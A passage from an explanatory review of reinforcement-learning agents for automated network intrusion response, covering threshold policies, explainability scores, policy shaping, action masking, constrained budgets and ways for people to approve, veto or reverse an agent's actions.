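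Some papers treat prevention as an optimal stopping problem, which means deciding when to act. At each step, the defender either continues as normal or takes the next defensive action on a fixed list. The last action blocks all outside access, which ends both the intrusion and the service.

At each step, the defender receives counts of severe alerts, less serious alerts and login attempts. It can't see whether an intrusion is under way, so it uses these counts to calculate a belief *b*, the probability that one is under way given everything it has observed so far.

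In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each step. Suppose the belief is 20%. Before the defender looks at the new counts, the belief rises to 20.8% because an intrusion may have just started. If the new counts are four times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, the odds quadruple and the belief rises to 51%. A second set of counts like this would raise it to 81%.

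Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy compares this belief with a threshold. If *l* is the number of actions the defender has left, the rule is

take the next action if b ≥ α(l), where α(1) ≥ α(2) ≥ … ≥ α(L)

L is the total number of actions. The thresholds rise as the defender works through the list, so it needs the strongest evidence for the last and most disruptive action. The table lists the three actions in their experiments, with invented thresholds:

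| Action | Effect | Invented threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke all user certificates | Recovers accounts the attacker has taken over | 50% |
| Block addresses the IDS has flagged | Cuts off suspicious outside machines | 70% |
| Block all incoming traffic | Cuts off everyone | 90% |

With these thresholds, the defender in the example would revoke the certificates when its belief reached 51% and block the flagged addresses at 81%. An operator could see which counts had raised the belief, how far it was above the threshold, and how much more evidence the defender would need before closing the gateway.

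The program starts with random thresholds. It nudges them in a random direction and runs a simulated episode, then nudges them the opposite way and runs another. It moves the thresholds towards whichever version earned more reward, and repeats the process. It learns at most three numbers, whereas Alavizadeh and colleagues' small traffic classifier has about 14,800 adjustable weights.

During training, the thresholds are slightly blurred so that the program can improve them gradually. For example, with a threshold of 50%, the defender acts about 2% of the time when its belief is 45% and 98% of the time when it is 55%.

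### Testing the thresholds on emulated machines

Hammar and Stadler built an emulated network of 31 components, including working servers, an IDS and programs that imitated clients. They measured alerts and logins over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds each, about a week in total, and used the measurements to build a faster simulator. They trained the policies in the simulator for 10,000 episodes, then tested them against attacks in the emulated network.

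There are three attackers. The novice guesses passwords and scans noisily, and revoking certificates is enough to stop it. The experienced attacker is quieter, and stopping it takes two defensive actions. The expert doesn't guess passwords, and stopping it takes all three actions.

The learned policies prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom acted before one had begun. They clearly beat a rule that acted on every alert and Snort, a widely used IDS that the researchers had set to block traffic. Their rewards came close to those of an ideal defender that knew exactly when the intrusion started. They did less well, and more often acted too early, against the experienced and expert attackers, whose alerts looked much like those from normal traffic.

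PPO also reached a nearly optimal policy in the simulator, although it took longer, so a readable policy performed about as well as a neural network on this problem. This was expected in theory, because the researchers had framed the problem so that a threshold policy would be optimal.

The emulated test is encouraging but not very independent of the training. The alert statistics used in training came from the same network, and the attackers followed the same fixed sequences in training and in the test. The researchers also ran only five emulated episodes each time they evaluated a policy, though they repeated the training five times.

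### What has to be true for the thresholds to work

The proof for several actions assumes that a higher alert count is at least as strong evidence of an intrusion as a lower one. If ten alerts are twice as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, twenty must also be at least twice as likely during an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler found this reasonable for the alerts they measured. An attacker who switched off logging could break the assumption, because unusually few alerts would then be a sign of intrusion. With a single defensive action, the threshold result holds without this assumption, but the defender would still need accurate statistics to calculate its belief.

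The model also gives the defender information that a real defender wouldn't have in advance, namely whether it faces the novice or the expert attacker. The researchers trained a separate policy for each attacker, with the right number of actions for that opponent.

The defender learns when to act, but the list determines what it does, so it can't choose to isolate the payroll server and leave the web server running. Because it uses only counts for the whole network, it could give a rise in severe alerts as its reason for acting but couldn't identify which machine was in danger.

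The thresholds depend on the rewards the designer chose. In the version with one action, a normal step of service earns 1 point, a step under attack loses 9, and stopping an attack earns 12.5. Acting when there is no attack earns nothing and ends the service. An operator who knows only that the gateway closes at 90% can't tell whether the designer gave enough weight to the customers it would cut off.

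Hammar and Stadler acknowledged that the fixed attacker and the fixed list limit practical use. A year later, they partly addressed the first limit in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) by letting the attacker choose when to begin and end an intrusion in response to the defender's strategy. They proved that the best strategies still have thresholds. The attacker's steps during the intrusion remain fixed.

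An adaptive attacker makes the defender's belief harder to interpret, because calculating it requires the attacker's strategy as well as the alert statistics. If the assumed strategy is wrong, a belief of 81% would look just as precise but could be much too high or too low.

### Watching an agent's preferences form

More recent work has returned to neural networks. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-layer framework that follows an agent throughout its training. One layer tracks the agent's broad strategy, such as when it moves from exploring a network to exploiting it, and the other tracks its preferences among individual actions. The agents are simulated attackers, mostly DQNs, in networks of 12 to 500 machines, but the researchers argue that the method would also work for defenders.

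One study averaged each action's Q-value over all the states the agent had visited and plotted how this average changed during training. The averages were low and similar at first, but later a few actions scored higher than the rest. In the largest network, the attacker came to prefer checking whether a machine ran Windows.

They also tracked the temporal-difference error, the gap between an old Q-value and its new target. A large gap means that the agent's estimates are still changing a lot. Tracking this error revealed problems that were not visible in the reward. In one experiment, the researchers disabled the attacker's favourite technique partway through training. The error rose about sevenfold, but the reward barely dipped because the attacker quickly found another route.

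The same measure helped explain why prioritised replay, which had worked well in Rushendra and colleagues' detector, lowered the final reward in Goel and colleagues' two largest networks. The error stayed high for longer, apparently because the agent kept returning to surprising experiences from which it no longer learned anything useful.

This is good evidence that the framework can help developers find faults in training. The framework is much less useful to an operator, because a rising Q-value shows when the agent came to prefer an action but not what in the current situation made it choose that action. Averaging over all states removes all information about the current situation.

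The same curve can also support opposite interpretations. In the 500-machine network, a PPO attacker came to strongly prefer connecting to Git, a service that stores source code. Goel and colleagues describe this connection as a critical step in the attack, but elsewhere they treat the agent's preference for it as a sign that its policy had collapsed. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing what the action achieves.

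Goel and colleagues compared their framework with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around a single decision. They rated the diagnostic value of their own framework "high" and that of the other two "low", but their criteria were whether a method could detect changes of phase and instability during training, which SHAP and LIME aren't meant to do. The ranking would probably be reversed for explaining why an agent had just isolated a particular server.

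### C-MADF and its transparency score

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine readable restrictions with neural networks that nobody can read directly. Their system, the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), works in four stages:

1. A program searches past logs for likely causes and effects, by testing which variables remain related once it accounts for others.
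2. It turns the result into a roadmap of an investigation. The agents can't go straight from a first alert to declaring the threat dealt with, for example, because they have to collect evidence in between.
3. Two double DQNs each choose among the moves the roadmap allows. Training rewards the "blue" agent mainly for dealing with threats and the "red" agent for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence.
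4. The system calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS). If the score is too low or the two agents disagree too much, a person makes the decision.

The program removes forbidden moves before the agents choose, which is safer than penalizing invalid actions, as in irs-partition. The roadmap also lets an operator check which stages the investigation went through before the agent acted.

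The ETS is a weighted average:

ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1, and each part is itself a weighted average of three measures:

| Part | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Clarity | A few inputs account for most of the decision; a simple linear model matches the Q-values nearby; small changes in the inputs don't alter the ranking of actions |
| Completeness | The agent met many similar states in training; it chooses a variety of actions in nearby states; many different inputs contribute |
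| Confidence | The best action has a clear lead; repeated estimates of its Q-value agree; the blue and red agents agree |

Clarity and completeness can conflict, because clarity rises when a few inputs dominate and completeness rises when many contribute. Averaging the scores can also hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a decision that scored 0.9 for clarity and completeness but only 0.2 for confidence would have an ETS of 0.67, the same as one that scored 0.67 on all three. The separate limit on disagreement would catch some of these cases, but not those in which both agents are unsure in the same way.

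The paper gives two ways to calculate the confidence measure. A disagreement of 1 between the agents contributes 0.37 in the main formula but 0.5 in the step-by-step algorithm, which also rescales the final score. Two organisations following the paper could therefore refer different decisions to their staff.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by fitting the score to a reliability target for each test scenario. The target depended on whether the recommended action was correct, fitted the causal graph, and stayed the same under small changes in the data. No operators rated the explanations. The researchers report that the score rises with the strength of the evidence and with agreement between the agents, but they give no figure for how strong these relationships are. The score is partly calculated from agreement, so some of the relationship between the two is expected.

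On a laboratory dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, C-MADF had a false positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three conventional detectors. Without the causal graph, its rate was 59.4%, so the graph's restrictions seem to prevent many false positives.

The reported precision of 99.7% is less impressive than it looks, because it implies that about 85% of the test records were attacks. Among a million flows that included 100 attacks, the same detector would catch 96 and raise about 18,000 false alerts. The ETS would be very valuable if it could pick out the doubtful alerts, but the researchers don't report how many false alarms it would have referred to a person.

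The roadmap could also forbid the right response. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often the agents make moves that the true causal graph would rule out, provided the learned graph contains few false links. The proof doesn't cover valid moves that the roadmap omits. The design reduces this risk by leaving uncertain moves available under closer monitoring, but a high-confidence error in the graph could still prevent an agent from isolating a machine when doing so would have stopped an attack.

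### Explaining afterwards or making the policy readable

Methods that explain an agent's decisions after training work with almost any agent. MiniCAGE's defender chooses among 145 combinations of action and target, a choice that thresholds on a single probability couldn't express. Before anyone deploys an agent, researchers can also use these methods to detect whether it relies on the wrong evidence.

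The explanation is only an approximation, though, and can mislead. SHAP and ablation ranked different evidence as most important for one of Foley and colleagues' agents. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate methods such as SHAP and LIME to produce misleading explanations. Even an accurate explanation of a past decision doesn't establish how the agent will act in the future.

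With a threshold policy, an owner can tell in advance what will trigger a shutdown. If the gateway closes when the estimated probability of an attack reaches 90%, the owner knows that 85% won't close it, and can raise the threshold before a busy sale. A DQN has no single number to adjust. However, a threshold policy is only as good as the model that estimates the probability, and the rule's simplicity may lead operators to overtrust an estimate based on old alert statistics.

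For a drastic action such as closing a gateway, a readable threshold seems the better choice where its assumptions roughly hold. The decision is a simple yes or no, a mistake affects everyone, and PPO did no better in the one direct comparison. Choosing which of a hundred machines to isolate is harder to reduce to a few numbers, so a neural network with an explanation of each decision may be the best option in that case.

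A designer could also combine thresholds with a DQN. Hammar and Stadler suggest learning one policy for when to act and another for what to do. Thresholds could serve as the first policy and a DQN as the second. An operator would then have a reliable explanation for why the defender acted at that moment, but a less reliable one for why it chose that machine.

### Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

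None of these studies shows that explanations help operators. Foley and colleagues call it "critically important" that operators understand an agent's decisions, but their experiments measured only the agents. Hammar and Stadler suggest that thresholds could determine when to alert a person, but they didn't test this with people. Goel and colleagues leave trials with practitioners to future work. Zhang and colleagues do too, and propose measuring how long operators take to decide, how often they overrule the system and how much mental effort they need to use it.

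A good trial would show operators the same proposed actions with and without explanations, and many of the proposals would be wrong. It would count both the justified proposals that operators reject and the mistaken ones they approve, because a convincing explanation could make people approve more proposals whether or not they are justified. Suppose an agent proposes 160 isolations and one in 16 is justified, the same proportion as for alerts from Rushendra and colleagues' best detector. Without explanations, operators might approve 8 of the 10 justified isolations and 30 of the 150 mistaken ones. If explanations raised those numbers to 9 and 45, operators would stop one more attack but disconnect 15 more machines by mistake.

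## Adding operators' priorities to an agent trained only for reward

An operator who understands why an agent shut down a server may still disagree with the decision. The agent may have interpreted the evidence correctly but given too little weight to the customers it cut off. The organisation could retrain the agent with a different reward, adjust its choices after training, forbid some actions, or limit the harm it can cause.

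### What ethical constraints would cover

An ethical constraint limits what an agent may do for the sake of the people affected. For a system that responds to intrusions, at least four kinds matter:

- Availability: legitimate users can keep using the services they need.
- Proportionality: a response is no more disruptive than the threat and the evidence justify.
- Privacy: the system inspects and stores no more of people's traffic than it needs to.
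- Fairness: people whom the system wrongly blocks regain access quickly, and wrongful blocks don't fall mainly on the same groups.

These can conflict. Reading the contents of more messages might prevent some wrongful blocks, for example, but at the expense of privacy.

Unfair treatment doesn't require intent. Many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one shared address, often without the customers knowing. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, 2025) studied these addresses using traffic data from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Websites restricted the rate of requests from shared addresses three times as often as from other addresses, even though bots made up a smaller share of the traffic (7% on average, against 13.1%). Addresses in much of Africa and South Asia have especially many users, so people there are more likely to have their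 requests restricted because of something a stranger did.

Conventional rules imposed the restrictions, but a learning agent that blocks addresses could easily do the same. If its reward subtracts one point for each address it wrongly blocks, the penalty is the same whether the address serves a household of three or 1,000 mobile customers. Giotsas and Fayed's classifier identifies shared addresses with 98% accuracy, so a designer could use it to set a higher penalty for blocking them.

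### How a single reward hides trade-offs

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* splits the standard CAGE 2 reward into penalties for downtime and for intrusion, but the agent receives only their sum. A total of −20 could mean two disruptions of the operational server or 20 restores, and these would affect quite different people.

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, object that adding up the costs fixes the trade-off before training and gives the user no way to change it. They instead kept two separate scores on an enlarged version of the CAGE 2 network. One was the standard reward, and the other counted how many network ports a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. They trained 11 PPO agents with different weights on the two scores. These are the average results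 for three of them:

| Weight on defence | Weight on user access | Defence score | Access score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 | 1.0 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The agent with mixed weights gave users twice as much access as the agent trained purely for defence, but scored 472 points lower on defence. Ignoring defence altogether increased access by only another 14% and lowered the defence score by a further 3,418 points. An organisation that trained only the pure-defence agent would never learn that the mixed one was possible.

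Two scores still leave out a lot of information. The 472 points could come from 47 disruptions of the operational server or from 472 unnecessary restores. The agent can also raise the access score by starting extra services, even if nobody needs them.

Training took about four hours for each set of weights, so covering many combinations of priorities would be slow. O'Driscoll and colleagues also trained a single network to produce whatever balance a user requested, but its behaviour hardly changed with the request.

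### Three servers outside the reward

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, by Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), tests a way to change an agent's priorities without retraining it. The researchers used a modified CAGE 2 network of 16 machines, three of which are critical: an authentication server, a database and a front-end server. They adapted a measure of damage from Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, which links these servers to the three traditional goals of information security:

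| Goal | What it protects against | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised access to data | Authentication, database |
| Integrity | Unauthorised changes to data | Authentication, front end |
| Availability | Disruption of services | All three |

The researchers then removed the three servers from the reward and trained a PPO agent on the remaining reward. Its alignment score, the share of steps on which its action served a given goal, was zero for all three goals. A defender that only watched the network also scored zero.

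This result follows from the experiment's design. It confirms that an agent will ignore what its reward omits, but it isn't evidence that PPO agents usually neglect important servers. Leaving the servers out of the reward makes the rest of the experiment easier to interpret, because any protection they receive must come from the priorities added later.

### Blending two policies

The method, called policy shaping, leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its choices with those of a second policy:

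π = (1 − α)π_RL + α·π_align

Here π_RL gives the probability that the trained agent would choose each action, and π_align gives higher probabilities to actions that serve the operator's goal. The operator sets α between 0, which uses only π_RL, and 1, which uses only π_align.

To build π_align, a program scores each action by how much it would prevent or repair damage to the relevant servers in the next step. It measures the distance d between that score and the best attainable score, then assigns the action a probability proportional to e^(−d).

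Suppose the attacker has taken over the database, the operator's goal is confidentiality, and there are only two possible actions. Restoring the database achieves the best attainable score, so its distance is 0. Restoring an office server does nothing for confidentiality and has a distance of 2. The alignment policy gives them weights of 1 and 0.135, which become probabilities of 88% and 12%. The trained agent has never had a reason to protect the database, so suppose it gives that action only 5%:

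| Action | Trained agent (α = 0) | Equal blend (α = 0.5) | Alignment policy (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database | 5% | 47% | 88% |
| Restore the office server | 95% | 53% | 12% |

The scale of the distances matters much more when there are many actions. The 16-machine network has 178 actions. If all of them except restoring the database had a distance of 2, the alignment policy would restore the database only 4% of the time. In the experiments, the policy chose a suitable action on practically every step, so either the distances were much larger (about 10 would be enough) or the program took the highest-scoring action.

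The researchers also tested an adaptive rule that sets α to 0 while the relevant servers are safe and to 1 when the agent observes that the attacker has hit one. In the example, the chance of restoring the database would rise from 5% to 88% after the attack.

### What shaping gained and what it cost

The researchers compared shaping with the usual alternative, which is to retrain the agent with a bonus for protecting the critical servers. They trained five agents for each method and tested them over episodes of 200 steps. The table shows results for the confidentiality goal against an attacker that seeks out the critical servers:

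| Defender | Alignment score | Damage to critical servers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches only | 0 | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| PPO, standard reward | 0 | 0.61 | −588 |
| PPO, retrained with the largest bonus | 0.90 | 0.27 | −723 |
| Equal blend (α = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.29 | −991 |
| Alignment policy only (α = 1) | 1.00 | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.52 | 0.28 | −970 |

Every method roughly halved the damage. The damage score weights confidentiality at 0.6 and the other two goals at 0.2 each, so protecting the two confidential servers doesn't reduce it to zero.

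The alignment policy scored almost twice as high on alignment as the adaptive rule but prevented hardly any more damage, so most of its extra actions achieved little. The damage score is therefore a better guide than the alignment score for deciding whether to use the method.

With those extra actions, the alignment policy scored worse on the standard reward than a defender that only watched. Each restore subtracts one point and an episode has 200 steps, so restores can explain at most 200 of the 449 extra points it lost. The attacker therefore probably did more damage elsewhere while the agent concentrated on two servers.

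The retrained agent did best on this small network, with an average alignment score of 0.91 across the three goals. But it needed a separate training run for each goal, whereas an operator could change α immediately.

The adaptive rule's average alignment score was only slightly higher than that of an equal blend, with α fixed at 0.5 (about 0.52 compared with 0.51). Its advantage is clearer against other attackers. When the attacker ignored the critical servers, the adaptive agent lost 731 points, almost the same as the unmodified agent's 729, while the equal blend lost 804. When the attacker went straight for the confidential servers, the adaptive agent had less damage than the equal blend (0.17 compared with 0.28) and a better reward (−368 compared with −442).

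The adaptive rule's main weakness is that it acts only after the attacker has hit a critical server. That may be acceptable if the attacker has interrupted a service, because restoring the server can bring the service back. It is much worse if the attacker has copied a customer database, because restoring the server doesn't undo the theft. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues suggest raising α at the first signs of an attack instead. On a real network, that would also make the agent react to false alerts, which caused much of the unnecessary disruption in the test on 37 running machines.

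### Larger networks

The researchers repeated the experiment on larger networks, with up to 12 critical servers. These are the alignment scores, averaged over the three goals, against the attacker that seeks out those servers:

| Machines | Retrained with the largest bonus | Alignment policy only | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 31 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 46 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
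| 61 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Retraining nearly stopped working on the largest network. The researchers suggest that the bonus became too rare relative to the standard reward for the agent to learn from it. Shaping avoids this problem because its alignment policy doesn't have to learn anything.

The damage scores are more mixed. For confidentiality on 61 machines, the retrained agent scored only 0.06 on alignment but still reduced damage from 0.61 to 0.35, close to the adaptive rule's 0.32. For availability, retraining did not reduce damage, while the adaptive rule reduced it to 0.08.

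That protection came at a very high price. These are the rewards when the goal was availability:

| Machines | PPO, standard reward | Watches only | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −588 | −3,199 | −1,842 |
| 31 | −1,054 | −5,483 | −5,353 |
| 46 | −2,102 | −8,343 | −11,206 |
| 61 | −2,358 | −9,248 | −17,074 |

On the two largest networks, the adaptive agent did worse by the standard reward than no defence. The abstract says that adaptive shaping preserves core defence performance, which is roughly true on the small network but clearly false on these two. Performance fell less for the other two goals. For confidentiality on 61 machines, for example, the adaptive agent lost 4,332 points, less than half as many as the defender that only watched.

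The largest losses exceed what the published reward formula allows. On 61 machines, the formula limits the loss to 72 points per step: one for each machine, one for a restore and ten for a disruption. With availability as the goal, the alignment policy lost about 96 points per step. The simulator may subtract ten points for every disrupted machine instead of ten in total. Without a breakdown of the losses, it is hard to know which parts of the network the agent gave up.

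### Using policy shaping with a DQN

A DQN outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so a designer has to convert them before blending. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* for a Q-learning agent that plays text-based games. They used the softmax function, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^Q(s,a).

Converting Q-values to probabilities with softmax changes the agent's behavior even before any blending. If isolating a machine has a Q-value of 7.2 and leaving it alone has 6.9, a DQN always isolates it. After softmax, the agent isolates it only 57% of the time. If the designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the Q-values would be 72 and 69, and the probability would be 95%. The same α would then have less influence, even though the agent's preferences were the same. Dividing the Q-values by an adjustable constant before the conversion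 can correct this, but someone has to choose the constant.

The adaptive rule avoids the problem because it never blends the Q-values with the alignment policy. The program can take the action with the highest Q-value while all the critical servers are safe and follow the alignment policy when any of them is not.

In the text games, shaping reduced harmful behaviour but also made the agent play much worse:

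| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Q-learning | 29.7 | 162 |
| Equal blend (α = 0.5) | 15.6 | 100 |
| Alignment policy only (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 |

The equal blend reduced violations to the level of random play but kept only about a fifth of the Q-learner's lead in points. The violations column averages over agents that were each shaped against one kind of behaviour, so it understates the effect on the targeted behaviour. For instance, shaping an agent fully against killing reduced its score for killing from 162 to 50.

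### Forbidding actions outright

Reward shaping changes how likely the agent is to choose an action, so a harmful action can remain possible. Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. With a DQN, the program picks the permitted action with the highest Q-value. In the web shop, Cardellini and colleagues penalised invalid actions instead of masking them.

The designer should also apply the mask to the training target. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the next state offers a forbidden shutdown worth 8 and a permitted action worth 5. The correct target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but without the mask it would be 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Training on the unmasked target would lead the agent to seek states that are valuable only if it can break the rule.

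Masking works well for a simple rule such as "never disconnect the patient records server". But it can miss indirect harm. For example, the agent might still disconnect the authentication server that doctors need to open those records. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) uses masks in a simulated industrial network to speed up learning, and leaves masks based on safety-critical rules to future work.

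A shield can look further ahead by using a model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in each state, then blocking actions whose risk is above a limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in a small grid world where an agent could slip into lava. With risk limits of 1% or 0.1%, shielded agents rarely broke the safety rule and earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept breaking the rule.

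Building the shield's model is the hard part on a real network. The model could assume the worst about the attacker, but the shield might then block almost every action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that an agent can't learn properly if only one or a few actions can be verified as safe, because that leaves the agent too little to explore.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2021) describes a similar check for cyber defence, in which a logic solver tests whether an agent's actions meet a set of requirements and the result is used to update the policy. Like the causal graph that Zhang and colleagues use, the solver can enforce only what someone has written down or a program has learned, so a user left out of the requirements remains unprotected.

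### Capping harm over an episode

Some actions are acceptable occasionally but not hundreds of times a day. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) handles this by measuring each kind of harm separately from the reward and limiting its expected total. The agent maximises its expected reward within those limits. An operator can then ask for "at most 50 restores" without working out how many points to deduct for each one.

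*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applied this idea to the fourth CAGE challenge, where five agents defend a network for 500 steps. The budgets for each episode were 50 restores, 20 firewall changes and 10 restores made with no alert visible to the agent. Silva chose these as test values and says a real organisation would need to set its own.

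Training subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost and adjusts λ after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average cost − budget))

If the agents average 355 restores against a budget of 50, λ rises by 3.05. If they later average 15.5, λ falls by about 0.35 per batch until it reaches zero. The program finds a suitable penalty through training. A separate guard is supposed to block any action whose budget has run out.

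These are the main results, with rewards closer to zero being better:

| Defender | Reward | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Simple rule | −8,124 | 116 | 100% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426 | 100% |
| PPO without budgets | −3,979 | 355 | 100% |
| PPO with budgets | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| PPO with budgets and extra safety features | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

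The budgets reduced restores by 96%. But the constrained agents lost slightly more points than a defender that did nothing, which stayed within the budget in every episode. Silva argues that an organisation has to accept the lower reward to get an agent it could deploy. That argument would be more convincing if the agent had protected the network better than no defence.

Better agents might not have to give up so much. Silva's unconstrained PPO agents trained for only 200 episodes and lost about 4,000 points. KEEP loses only about 191 in the same challenge, and its restore penalties imply about 78 restores per episode. Reducing KEEP's restores to 50 would be a much smaller change than reducing those of Silva's agents from 355.

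The restore counts may also be too high. A restore takes five steps, so 426 of them would keep the random defender's five agents busy 85% of the time, which is implausible for agents choosing among many kinds of action. Silva counts actions by name, and this simulator discards orders sent to a busy agent, so the totals probably include restores that never happened.

The guard doesn't seem to have worked consistently either. In a further test of 100 episodes, the agents averaged 105 firewall changes against the budget of 20. Even if all five agents made a change just as the budget ran out, a working guard would have stopped them at 24. An organisation that relied on such a limit would need to test its enforcement separately from the agent.

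A budget on the average number of restores also allows some episodes to go far over it. If 90 episodes used 10 restores each and another ten used 400 each, the average would be 49, just within the budget. Silva sensibly reports both the average and how often episodes exceed the limit, though the training method controls only the average.

For a narrower problem, there is better evidence that formal methods can protect availability. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, studied a service that runs as several copies. One level of control decides when to recover a copy, and the other decides how many copies to run. In an emulated network with ten types of intrusion, their system improved availability and reduced operating costs compared with existing intrusion-tolerant systems. With extra copies, the defender can repair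 one machine without cutting off users, which most of the simulated agents cannot do.

### Priorities without a measure

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues tested security goals, which differ from ethical constraints with similar names. Their confidentiality score concerns data that an attacker might reach, so a defender could score perfectly while reading every employee's email. Privacy would require a separate limit on what the defender inspects and keeps.

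Their availability score has a similar gap. It gives credit for restoring a server the attacker has hit, even though the restore takes the server offline for a step. The standard reward does penalise restores but, as in the web shop, it doesn't account for how many people are using the server.

Silva's budget for restores without a visible alert comes closest to a test of proportionality, but it is very loose because one alert anywhere in the part of the network an agent monitors is enough to justify restoring any machine there. It also doesn't measure whether a milder action would have worked, such as removing a malicious program while leaving the machine on.

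None of these cyber-defence experiments measured fairness. Measuring it would require recording who lost access, for how long and whether they had done anything wrong, then comparing the results between groups. That data can't come from a simulated user that checks random ports, because it doesn't represent anyone in particular.

Policy shaping could probably add such priorities if designers had suitable data. The text games came with labels for spying and unfairness, and full shaping reduced the agent's spying score from 130 to 78 and its unfairness score from 172 to 90. To do the same for network defence, people would have to label how each response affects users' privacy and access, and these effects would often depend on the organisation. Cutting off one laptop might be trivial in an office but dangerous if a nurse is using it to check a patient's medication.

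## Keeping people able to approve, stop or reverse an agent's decision

An agent may disconnect a laptop that a nurse is using, and nobody can list every such case in advance. Someone on the ward could prevent or quickly correct the mistake, but only if the agent's designers provided a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Many researchers in this field want a defender that works without people, mainly for speed.

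### The argument from speed

Sadovnik (2024), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argues that professional criminals and a shortage of skilled defenders have left organisations unable to handle the volume of new attacks, and that attackers' use of AI will make this worse. Sadovnik concludes that defenders must automate detection and mitigation or be overwhelmed. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the goal as systems that can act "without human tasking". CSET expects these agents to do some of the work of human defenders, but fast enough to keep up with digital attacks.

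The argument against waiting for approval is strongest for attacks that spread by themselves. If the number of compromised machines doubles every minute, one compromised machine becomes 32 during a five-minute wait.

But acting quickly also lets more mistakes take effect before anyone can look at the evidence. In the earlier example of a million flows, blocking every flow that triggered an alert would cut off 9,999 legitimate ones.

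Researchers who reported good results with a DQN also wanted to keep people involved. Dutta and colleagues' agent stopped up to 95% of simulated attacks, though against the most skilled attacker it had stopped only 57% by the middle stages. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity Defenders Are Expanding Their AI Toolbox* (2023), their coauthor Arnab Bhattacharya said that AI was "nowhere near" ready to replace human analysts and that their guidance was still important. Bhattacharya explained that AI can be good at defending against a specific strategy but is worse at understanding all the approaches an attacker might take.

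AI has improved a lot since 2023, but later tests of reinforcement learners still support that reason for human oversight. McFadden and colleagues' agents did far worse against an attacker they hadn't faced in training. In Nyberg and colleagues' test on 37 running machines, people clearly beat the trained agents, even though the agents could act every 30 seconds.

Speed is therefore a good reason to let an agent act against some attacks before a person approves, but a much weaker reason to leave people unable to undo the action afterwards.

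### Four ways for a person to intervene

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it | The attack continues during the wait |
| Veto | The agent announces an action, and a person can halt it during a countdown or while it is under way | It fails if nobody is watching |
| Reversal | The agent acts at once, and a person can undo the action later | Some effects are permanent |
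| Deferral | The agent decides clear cases itself and passes uncertain ones to a person | Nobody sees the agent's confident mistakes |

The right choice depends on how quickly the action has to happen and how easily someone can undo it.

An intrusion prevention system has only milliseconds to decide whether to drop a packet, so a person cannot approve each decision. Approval is also mostly unnecessary, because many connections automatically resend a lost packet. The harm comes from a block that keeps dropping packets from the same address, and people can reverse such a block. It could expire after ten minutes unless someone renewed it, and an administrator could have a switch that turned off all automatic blocking.

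Isolating a laptop interrupts its user's work, but an administrator can reconnect it quickly. If the evidence is strong, the agent can isolate the laptop immediately and tell both the user and an analyst how to reverse the decision. If the evidence is weaker, a one-minute countdown would give them time to object. Isolation must also leave a channel open for administrators. An early version of Nyberg and colleagues' isolation command stopped the machine from sending alerts, and a similar fault could prevent anyone from reconnecting it remotely.

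An industrial controller runs physical equipment such as a pump or valve. Stopping the controller suddenly could damage machinery or endanger people, and restarting it wouldn't undo the damage. Before stopping it, the agent needs approval from someone who understands the physical process, which may mean a plant operator as well as a security analyst. The designer also has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. It could take a milder step in the meantime, such as blocking outside connections to the controller while the pump keeps running.

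Some common actions in cyber gyms are harder to reverse than they look. Restoring a machine from a clean image erases any files its user saved since the image was made, along with evidence of how the attacker got in. Copying the disk first would make the action reversible, but would take time that these simulators don't count.

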